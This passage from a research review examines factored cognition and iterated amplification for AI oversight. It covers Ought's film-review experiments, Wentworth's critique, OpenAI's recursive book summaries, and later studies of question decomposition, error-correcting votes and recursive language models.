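One of the false claims was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The tree had four subclaims under it: the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. In fact the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Together the subclaims look like good support for the false claim, but the last one is only about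 the film spreading, not its political statement.

The judges didn't notice the gap. The expert who wrote the rebuttal couldn't point it out, because rebuttals could only quote the review, and no sentence in it denied the claim. The conclusion would not follow from the four subclaims even if they were all accurate, so checking them more carefully could not have caught the error. According to Ought, judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false positives.

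This failure has a plausible remedy, which is to let rebuttals contain explanations as well as quotations. Another kind looks harder to fix. One tree claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the review as calling them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, Ought describes the pattern like this:

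P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who reads only the quotation should think the claim is probably true, while someone who reads the review would know it is almost certainly false. Correcting the first impression depends on scattered details, such as one of the activists having graduated from college. A rebuttal could be only 200 characters long, while the review might have 5,000.

True claims could fail for a similar reason. One review never says that the film is good, but one of its paragraphs makes this clear by describing scene after scene with evident sympathy. No single sentence from that paragraph is convincing. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to half of the false negatives. Judging it is a small example of the thinking that Christiano feared might be impossible to divide safely. Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence, but did not test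 this. However, mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false negatives.

The team listed many other weaknesses. The same expert wrote both the claim and its argument, and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment, and some people judged several steps of the same tree. The choice of claims would, if anything, have made the method look better than it is, so the modest accuracy isn't encouraging. But the very large disagreement between judges suggests that many of them didn't fully understand the task, and better instructions might have fixed that. Ought thought it might be worth starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

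### Wentworth's objection

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted these failures. He said his considered view was kinder, but his deliberately one-sided polemic is the best-known case against factored cognition. In his view HCH, the ideal limit of iterated amplification, is an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies consist mostly of decent people who want to help, but they still do badly because coordination is hard and people who see only part of a problem split it in the wrong places. A participant in the relay had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work, until one person ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

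Wentworth accepted that some problems can be split, as production lines show, but he argued that an alignment method based on splitting has to work for every subproblem that matters, so a single one that people cannot split is enough to make the method fail. He also worried that in a very large tree of workers, the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones rather than the most accurate, even if everybody means well. A worker near the bottom could ignore the question and return an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. If the message convinces each reader in turn, it gets passed on, whether or not it is true.

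A commenter who largely shared his view described teams of about ten people designing complicated devices. The team members constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and only someone who understood both the laser and the algorithm would think of it. The commenter thought such a project would collapse if the ten were replaced with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time.

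Other researchers replied that copies of a model differ from employees. Copies don't compete for promotion, and when one copy learns a way of working together, all of them can use it, whereas a company has to teach it to each new person. Wentworth accepted the point about shared learning but thought that, in that case, somebody should test such elaborate ways of working with people first. He was less convinced by the point about promotion, because he had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared the same goal.

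The defenders also had specific complaints about the evidence. They argued that the trees were tiny. A hundred rounds in which each worker has two helpers would approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ people, and results from dozens of volunteers are little evidence of what such a team could do. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so somebody would have to explain why this one should get better. The defenders also objected that participants had little practice, since no company would expect strangers to work well together in their first hour, and that ten minutes was very short. One defender said he would have been significantly more optimistic about the relay if each player had had 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

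Before anyone played a relay, that same researcher predicted in writing that one hard problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. He thought that on an easier problem the fifth player might ignore the notes and work out the answer. Since the critic and the defender both expected the relay to go badly, the result gives little reason to prefer either view. It does count against the more hopeful idea that people will find good ways of splitting problems once they have the right rules and some feedback. Ought held that idea for a while about its evaluation games.

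Slowness isn't in itself a serious objection to iterated amplification, since distillation is supposed to remove the delay of working through the tree. A group that takes twelve times as long as one person could still be a useful teacher if it can answer questions that none of its members could answer alone. It would be much more damaging if practised participants, with plenty of time and large trees, still couldn't match one ordinary person who sees the whole task, but Ought's experiments didn't reach the point of testing this.

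But if the defenders can always reply that a small group's failure is compatible with success at an enormous scale, then feasible experiments with people may support the hypothesis but can hardly refute it. Christiano had hoped that experiments would resolve this kind of disagreement. They could do so only if the defenders said in advance what size of tree and how much training ought to be enough for a given task. Wentworth's position is no easier to test, because he can accept any number of successes on tasks that happen to split well.

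Nobody appears to have published a larger version of the film-review experiment. Evans (2020) shared the results on a discussion forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later asked there whether these experiments had been the last, since he could find nothing more recent. By then Ought had turned to forecasting and to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models.

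## OpenAI's book summaries, 2021

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) combined human participants with a trained model, where Ought's experiments and the 2018 puzzle experiments had each used only one of these. The OpenAI team, which published the study in September 2021, used human feedback to train GPT-3, a large language model, to summarise whole novels. The model summarises short passages, then summarises those summaries, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. Paul Christiano was one of the team's two managers, and the study is still the best-known use of his idea with human feedback on ordinary language.

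Novels suited the purpose because summaries of them take a long time to judge. The team's labellers, paid workers who wrote and rated summaries, needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. But people can read a whole novel, so the team could ask someone who knew the book to rate the finished summary. OpenAI's announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), called the project the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques".

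### The tree for one book

Ought's experiments had left open how many real tasks people can split usefully. Wu and colleagues avoided that difficulty by choosing book summarisation, a task that a program could split. The program cuts the book into passages, at chapter boundaries or other breaks in the text if possible, and groups neighbouring summaries for the next level of summarising.

GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and three English words make about four tokens, so the limit is roughly 1,500 words. With the average numbers and the length limits that the paper gives, the tree for one book looks like this:

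| Level | Summaries | What the model reads for each one | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Groups of passages | 20 | Usually 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Larger groups | 3 | Up to 8 group summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | The 3 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

(The three summaries in the third row follow from dividing 20 by the limit of eight.)

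The model shortens a novel of about 120,000 tokens to at most 25,600 tokens, then to 3,840, 1,152 and finally 384. It writes 224 summaries in total, and only the 200 at the lowest level draw directly on the novel's text.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also reads as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it sees the end of what it wrote about pages 1 to 4. It never sees anything from later in the book.

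OpenAI published some of these trees online. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692 words, and then one of 116 words.

### How people trained the model

The labellers first wrote summaries, and the summariser learned to imitate them. The labellers then compared pairs of summaries that the summariser had written. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which summary a labeller would prefer, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The 2018 experiment had used only imitation.

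Labellers worked on one summary in the tree at a time. To get feedback on a group summary, the system first used an existing model to summarise the passages below it. A labeller then read those passage summaries in place of the book and either wrote a summary of them or chose the better of two. This is a simple form of the amplification step, because the labeller could judge a summary covering 6,000 or more tokens of the novel after reading a fifth as much text.

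Splitting books into smaller summarization tasks saved a lot of time. A labeller took 10 to 15 minutes to write a summary for one task or to make a set of three comparisons. Wu and colleagues estimate that in the time spent on their roughly 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, labellers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

Training began with the opening passages of each book. The team added the first group summary once the passage summaries looked reasonable, and later moved on to the whole tree. The order mattered because labellers can give little useful feedback on a summary of incoherent text. Each improvement in the model also changed the texts it had to summarise at the next level. The team didn't measure how much harm this did, but found that more training on passages generally led to better-rated summaries one level up.

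A single model wrote the summaries at every level, after early trials with separate models had gone less well. A version trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that joins them did about as well on whole books as versions trained on the full tree. So the amount of human feedback doesn't have to grow with the length of the book. One of the researchers later described this as the main point of the work for alignment. But this result depends on the task being similar at every level. Summarising summaries is very much like summarising prose, whereas planning a transit system is less like checking one cost estimate.

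### What people who had read the books thought

For the main test, the team used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7.

On average, the best model's summaries were rated far below human ones, but a few reached human quality. According to OpenAI, the average human summary scored about 6. The model received a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries, or about six of 120 (three for each of 40 books), and a 5 for just over 15 per cent.

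Among the published samples, one of the model's summaries of *Dear Edward*, a novel about the only survivor of a plane crash, scored 6.0, and the best human summary scored 6.7. One summary of *In an Instant* scored 2.0. It says that a girl called Mo died in a camper crash, but two paragraphs later it describes her at a wedding, sending someone to dance with her mother. In the book, Mo's best friend is the girl who dies.

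The largest models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the smaller ones had 6 billion. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation at the larger size and improved on it less at the smaller. But the reinforcement learning models had also received much more human feedback, so the team ran a fairer test with the small model on opening passages. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation of 20,000 written summaries, and labellers could compare summaries about three times as fast as they could write them. This is useful evidence for distillation by reward, although it comes from the one level of the tree where labellers didn't need the model's help.

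Automatic benchmarks are harder to interpret. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the model scored 43.2 on a measure of shared words, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system, but some of those books may have been in GPT-3's training data. On NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, a separate model answered from the summaries and scored 21.6 on one measure. The best earlier method scored 32.0, and OpenAI corrected its announcement after learning of better earlier work. GPT-3 did about as well as the best earlier method when given only the questions, so a good score on NarrativeQA may largely reflect what a model memorized in training.

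The model also used its memory when it was supposed to be summarising. Its summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters who appear only in the original trilogy. When the researchers changed many of the names in a *Harry Potter* text, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort.

### Errors that climb the tree

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he was asking her to dance.

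The levels above can't correct this, and the training may have encouraged them to repeat it. Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge each summary against the text directly below it, not against the book. A labeller who reads that the heroine has received a proposal should prefer a summary that mentions it, since a proposal matters more than a dance. So a careful labeller can pass on a serious mistake by following the instructions.

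The *Romeo and Juliet* tree contains a similar error. In its final summary, Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave, but in the play he means to kill himself. The error probably comes from a speech in which he tells the poison to come with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee". The misreading of this one line seems to have persisted through every round of compression and taken up about a tenth of the final summary.

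The labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed one person's actions to another. They also found that it missed the essence of many stories, listed events instead of describing larger developments, and concentrated on the early part of a book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president. The model had particular trouble with books that used flashbacks or parallel worlds. Nonfiction was easier, and all six nonfiction books in the test were among the 11 highest-rated.

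Better models would presumably make fewer of the simple mistakes, but some of the losses come from splitting the book. A detail in chapter 2 of a mystery may matter only because of something in chapter 30, and the model has to decide whether to keep it before reading that far. Resentment between two characters might be the book's main theme but show only in 20 remarks, each too small for a chapter summary, so the lowest-level summaries would leave it out. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with film reviews whose opinion was spread over a whole paragraph.

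One remedy, suggested by a small, informal trial, is to tell the lower levels what to look for. The researchers reran the tree for each of 100 NarrativeQA questions, attaching the question at every step. By their own marking, the final texts answered 29 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Iterated amplification assumes an overseer who asks for particular facts, which the fixed tree did not allow. Running the whole tree for every question also took a lot of computation.

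### How much of iterated amplification the study used

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a specific version of iterated amplification, with a fixed decomposition and training that starts from the smallest tasks. They also say they did not distill the whole task into one model. In the full proposal, X would learn to go directly from a book to its summary. Here the trained model still needed all 224 steps for every new book. It had learned to do one step well, which is closer to the job of H', the network that imitated the overseer in the 2018 experiment. Distilling the whole tree would have required a model that could read an entire novel at once, and GPT-3 could read only a small part of one.

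The study therefore provides little evidence about the third claim, that distillation keeps the gain and that gains add up over rounds. Better passage summaries led to better group summaries, but the researchers noticed this in passing and did not measure it.

The study provides more evidence about errors, the subject of the fourth claim, and that evidence is mostly unfavorable. Summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than summaries at any single step. The paper attributes this to mistakes accumulating from level to level. Part of the difference may come from the judges, because those who rated whole-book summaries had read the book, while those who rated single steps had read only the input to that step. Nobody varied the depth of the tree while keeping everything else the same, so the two causes are hard to separate.

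Training on the upper levels also went badly. The last of the large models, which had the most feedback from the full tree, was noticeably worse than the one before. Labellers agreed with each other less when the text they were judging from was incoherent, so feedback from high in the tree was probably less reliable. The researchers suggested several other possible explanations, including a bug, but didn't settle on any of them. Until someone explains this result, it is a reason to doubt that feedback stays useful as the overseer moves further from the original material.

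On the first claim, that people can split real tasks, the study shows only that one obvious way of splitting one task gives usable results, and the labellers did not decide what to ask. One of the researchers later wrote that the project was mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight, and that the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions. He gave the example of a character who appears in chapter 2 without an introduction. An overseer would want to ask who the character is and get the answer from a copy of the model that had read chapter 1.

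The second claim requires the composite to outperform a single copy. It trivially did, because one copy of GPT-3 could take in less than 2 per cent of an average novel at once. A meaningful comparison wasn't possible until models could read whole books.

The study tested the fifth claim, about the overseer's aims, more fully than its predecessors did, because it trained the model on real people's preferences at every step. Labellers looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and at higher levels they also looked for larger themes. People who had read the books then rated the results by the same criteria, which tested whether preferences about small steps add up to what people want from the whole. These preferences added up only in part, as the lists of events and missing themes show. The paper also concedes that a good summary is relatively easy to define, and that defining good behaviour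 is much harder on tasks where people disagree.

### After models could read whole books

OpenAI split the books into 600-token passages partly because GPT-3 had a short memory, a limit that has since disappeared. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can each read about a million tokens, the full text of each of 25 classics in a single prompt. The longest was *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at close to half a million words. They treat splitting as a workaround for the short context windows of early models.

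Reading a book in one go does not guarantee a good summary. Fu and colleagues also asked the models to summarise each book from memory. Summaries written with the full text were usually judged more complete, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, those written from memory did better in many of the comparisons. The same two models were the judges, and they were told to assess completeness, not accuracy. The experiment didn't include summaries made by splitting a book into parts, so it can't show whether that works better than reading the book in one go.

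Ou and Lapata (2025) made that comparison in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens, on 194 books published after 2022 with an average length of 133,000 tokens. In one condition, the model read as much of the book as would fit and summarised it directly. In another, it summarised 8,000-token pieces and merged the results. The larger version of the model scored 42.2 by merging and 35.2 by reading directly, on a scale from 0 to 100 for agreement with the facts in an expert's summary.

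This modestly supports the second claim on a real task. However, merging used many more calls to the model, and direct reading cut off the ends of the longer books. The advantage also disappeared on a measure of consistency with the source, where the scores were 57.8 and 57.9. When the researchers checked individual statements about one novel by hand, 59 per cent were correct after merging and 60 per cent after direct reading.

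Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify a model's inventions, the same problem seen with *Pride and Prejudice*. Their best method lets the model see selected sentences from the book each time it merges summaries. It raised agreement with the expert summaries to 45.6 and the share of correct statements about the one novel to 73 per cent. The OpenAI team had similarly wanted to let labellers go back to the original when a summary looked confusing, but ruled this out in 2021, partly because of GPT-3's limited context window.

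Most of this later work keeps the tree of summaries but doesn't use human labellers. Researchers now usually prompt an existing model for the summaries without training it further. *BooookScore* (2023) found that merging summaries gives more coherent but less detailed results than updating one running summary, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still uses merging, with pieces of about 2,048 tokens. Splitting may well have other benefits for models, since *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) reports faster learning from recursive calls even when the whole task fits in the context window. But these findings are about getting good output from a model, and none of the work involves labellers learning to supervise one.

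Long context windows have made book summaries a weak test of whether a model needs decomposition. But checking the summaries is about as hard for labellers as before, because a novel still takes 12 hours to read. People can judge whether a summary is coherent by reading it alone, but as *FABLES* (2024) points out, they have to go back to the book to judge whether it is faithful. Ou and Lapata report that this checking costs $200 to $250 per book and takes ten hours, on top of the time to read the book, so they checked only one book themselves.

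A present-day version of the experiment could let the model read the whole novel and give the tree only to the labeller, to check the model's summary. The OpenAI researcher who regretted the simple decomposition made a similar point in 2021, saying that alignment work should try to oversee the longest texts a model can handle. A model that can read the whole book could also learn to produce the tree's final summary directly from it, a distillation step that was not possible with GPT-3.

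## Language models that split questions into parts

Ought's participants took an hour or more to answer a question that one person could answer in ten minutes. A language model can write subquestions, answer each one in a separate call and combine the answers within seconds, so researchers can build much larger trees of subquestions and run them many times. Most experiments of this kind use only the amplification step: they compare the combined answers with those from a single call, but don't train the model on the better answers.

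### Early tests on arithmetic and medical papers

In an early example, EleutherAI, an open research group, looked for evidence of factored cognition in GPT-3. It chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it. The first task was to evaluate nested expressions such as `(9 + (1 - 3) * 7) * 6`. In one condition, GPT-3 was given ten examples of expressions simplified one operation at a time, and it wrote out the steps for a new expression. In the other, the examples gave only the final answers.

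In the second task the work branched. A function h used two values of g, and each value of g used two values of f. Some calls to GPT-3 listed the values to find first, and others combined them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, direct | Branching, split | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
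| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy fell quickly as the problems got deeper. At depth 3, almost half of GPT-3's step-by-step responses to nested expressions were malformed, often because the brackets didn't match. Accuracy fell faster on the branching task, since one wrong value anywhere in the tree makes the result wrong. Some of that decline may be due to the prompts, as one of the published examples gives f(5) as 5 and then calculates with the correct value, 44.

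The step-by-step prompts also gave GPT-3 more computation, because they were longer and the model does a fixed amount of work for each token. To check whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with spaces to the same length. Accuracy went down slightly, so extra length alone didn't help.

On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22.5 per cent with or without worked solutions. Guessing would score 20 per cent. EleutherAI thought the worked solutions left out the hard part, which is deciding which calculation a problem needs.

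In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought moved to a practical task, getting their research assistant, Elicit, to extract facts from medical papers. A developer writes a program that splits a question into calls to a language model, runs it on papers with known answers, finds the step that failed, and improves that step or splits it further. Despite the similar name, this method is not iterated amplification, because "iterated" refers to the developer's repeated revisions.

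The starting program picked the single paragraph that looked most relevant and asked a model from the GPT-3 family to answer from it. The final versions did much better on papers that the developers had held back for testing:

| Question about a clinical trial | Test answers | Starting program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
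| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |

On a set of questions about language-processing papers, accuracy rose from 38 to 69 per cent.

Much of the gain came from reading more of each paper. On the third question, the starting program wrongly answered 51 times that the paper didn't mention the matter, and each time it had picked the wrong paragraph. If it had always picked the right one, its accuracy would have been 77 per cent, higher than the final program's. The placebo results include a fairer comparison, in which a single call received the text of the paper. That call scored 69 per cent on the first question and 30 per cent on the second, so the final program still did clearly better.

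Some splits that seemed sensible barely helped. The developers split the question of whether a trial used a placebo into the steps they would follow themselves: list the groups in the trial, describe each group, ask whether one looks like a placebo group, and ask whether participants could tell which group they were in. This added almost nothing, because the last step always left the answer in doubt. Nearly all the improvement came from asking the same simple question about every paragraph. A short program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 per cent on this question, though it was very poor at describing the placebo. Of six revised programs for the third question, four scored between 54 and 58 per cent, barely above the starting point.

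This is some evidence that people can split real tasks usefully, but the developers found the good splits by trial and error against known answers. On a task that nobody can grade, an overseer would have to tell a good split from a merely plausible one without known answers to check against.

### Whether the answer depends on the stated steps

Written subanswers are of little use to an overseer if the model reached its answer in some other way. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful when it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. The usual form is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps before answering. Earlier studies had found that this reasoning is often unfaithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting questions into parts makes the reasoning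 more faithful. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compared ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers subquestions in one continuous text. In factored decomposition, a separate model call answers each subquestion without seeing the original question, and a last call gets the original question together with the answers. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore using factored decomposition, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004 from separate calls, and answers yes.

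The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four existing tests. In one faithfulness check, they had the model plant a mistake in one step of its reasoning, continue from there and answer again. In another, the user's message suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
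| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

When the researchers planted a mistake in a chain of thought, the model still gave the same answer nine times out of ten, so the written steps apparently had little influence on the answer. Factored decomposition made the answer depend on the steps much more. It also reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't include it. But the three methods performed about equally well when the researchers biased the prompt differently, by making (A) the right answer in every example.

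Factored decomposition gave about 50 fewer correct answers than a chain of thought. The model scored 79.7 per cent when its examples contained no reasoning, so factored decomposition achieved only a third of the gain from a chain of thought. One problem was that the model sometimes generated a subquestion that made no sense without the original question. When it got no answer, it sometimes repeated the subquestion. On these questions, the composite did worse than a single copy that could reason at length, which counts against the second claim, that an overseer working with copies does better than one copy alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to split questions might change this.

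If the final answer follows from the subanswers, an overseer can check it by checking them. But a mistake in a subanswer is then also more likely to reach the final answer, as the result for planted mistakes shows. Iterated amplification needs answers that follow from their subanswers, so it also needs a way to keep mistakes rare.

### How errors add up, and how voting removes them

If each step is 99 per cent accurate, the chance of getting every step right is 37 per cent for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. A tree with a million subquestions therefore looks hopeless unless something corrects the errors along the way.

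In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried to correct errors by voting. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models tested earlier in 2025 had to write out the whole solution and nearly always failed when there were more than about six disks.

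Meyerson and colleagues used separate model calls for each move. Each call included the rules, the current position, the previous move and a simple strategy: move the smallest disk every other turn, always in the same direction, and on the remaining turns make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other.

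Suppose only two answers compete, and the right one gets each vote with probability p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If the wrong answer got n votes, the right one got n + k. Now swap every vote. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. Every winning sequence has such a partner, so

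P(wrong answer wins) / P(right answer wins) = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ

The chance of getting all s steps right is then

P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With 99 per cent accuracy per vote, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Required lead, k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance that the whole solution is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
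| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors about 99 times rarer and takes about one more call per step. So the number of votes per step only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead of five instead of four.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with k = 3. The formula gives a lead of three a 95 per cent chance of complete success if the model errs on fewer than about 0.36 per cent of votes. They also discarded responses that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because excessive length is usually a sign of confused reasoning. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, against around one in a thousand for shorter ones. The system made all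 1,048,575 moves correctly.

This is the strongest evidence so far that errors don't have to grow with the number of steps, which is part of the fourth claim. But the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the way to split the task into steps, and a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle. They also knew the right move at every step, so they could measure each model's error rate beforehand, choose the cheapest suitable model and calculate k.

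In a smaller trial, the model itself chose how to split each problem. Some calls to the model proposed ways to turn a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals and on the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent with two six-digit numbers. This is closer to factored cognition, although multiplication still has exact rules.

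### Why copies of one model share mistakes

The formula assumes that every vote has the same chance of being wrong, but some steps are harder for the model than others. Although the model's responses to the same prompt are separate random draws, a wrong first vote is a sign that the step is hard, so the second vote is more likely than usual to be wrong too.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for correlated errors by counting the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, the run should have had at most one or two such steps. They found many more when they included very long responses and badly formatted ones that a program had repaired. Discarding those responses removed some of the double errors.

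Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and one list began with 14 and ended with 2. Copies that got the move wrong misread this list in the same way, taking disk 14 for the top disk and putting disk 13 on it. The correct move eventually won, and its lead grew when the researchers collected extra votes.

The correct reading won because it was still the more common one. A wrong answer on even one of the million steps is enough to spoil the whole solution. Suppose that on just one step, copies of the model gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The right answer would win that step only 16 per cent of the time with a required lead of four votes, and less than 2 per cent of the time with a lead of ten.

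A step like this would also be hard to find in advance, because it barely changes the average error rate and a random sample of 10,000 steps would include it only about 1% of the time. Before the full run, the researchers had compared two sets of answers to 10,000 sampled steps and found no step that was wrong in both. This check was sensible but could not rule out a few bad steps among a million.

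Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models. Rewording could well have helped with move 10,241, where the problem was the order of a list. It would do little if the model lacked the necessary knowledge, because every copy would lack it. Different models may help more, although models trained on similar text probably share some mistakes too. In iterated amplification the helpers are normally copies of the model in training, so voting protects the overseer less than the table suggests.

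### Letting the model choose how to split

Unlike the Towers of Hanoi, most questions have no obvious next step, so somebody has to decide what to ask. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves this decision to the model. The system stores a long input as a variable in a Python session. The main model is given only basic facts about the input, such as its length and its first few words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to helper models. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a similar kind of recursion, in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back.

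Zhang and colleagues also varied the depth. At depth 0 the main model can write code but has no helpers. At depth 1 it can call helpers, and at depths 2 and 3 the helpers can write code and call helpers of their own. Comparing depth 0 with the others shows what splitting adds beyond the ability to run code. These are scores out of 100 on three of their tests:

| Model and test | Single call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
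|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

OOLONG requires a model to classify the entries in a long list and then add up the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition. GPT-5 scored near zero on OOLONG-Pairs in a single call, even though the inputs were about 32,000 tokens long, far below its limit of 272,000. With helpers, the model could have each entry classified separately and use code to form the pairs, but without them it had to guess each entry's class from keywords.

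This is good evidence that the second claim holds for GPT-5 on tasks where nearly every line of the input matters. The gain is more impressive because the helpers were copies of GPT-5-mini, a weaker model. But the tests were small, with 50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, did best with no helpers on CodeQA, which asks about collections of program files, and its score fell with each added level of helpers. Zhang and colleagues blame its frequent syntax errors. When the helpers also write code, they make the same kind of error, and their failures pass up to the main model. Errors therefore grew with depth here, contrary to the fourth claim.

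Zhang and colleagues later added results from LongCoT-mini, a 2026 collection of problems whose parts depend on one another. The problems demand long reasoning rather than long inputs. The percentages solved by GPT-5.2 were:

| | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With helpers | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
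| With helpers and hints on how to split | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Splitting problems up improved results overall but did much worse in maths and computer science, where one long chain of reasoning solved about four times as many problems. Hints from the researchers turned both losses into modest gains. The model was the same, so GPT-5.2 could evidently handle the parts once it had a good split, but often couldn't find one by itself. The large gains in logic and chess are harder to interpret because the comparison didn't test code without helpers, and a program can check chess moves without a language model.

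The hints supplied what the overseer is meant to supply in iterated amplification. The results are encouraging for the method because they suggest that a person who understands a problem's structure can help even a strong model a lot. But they give no reason to expect the same help on a problem that nobody yet knows how to divide.

### Repeated attempts as a rival to splitting

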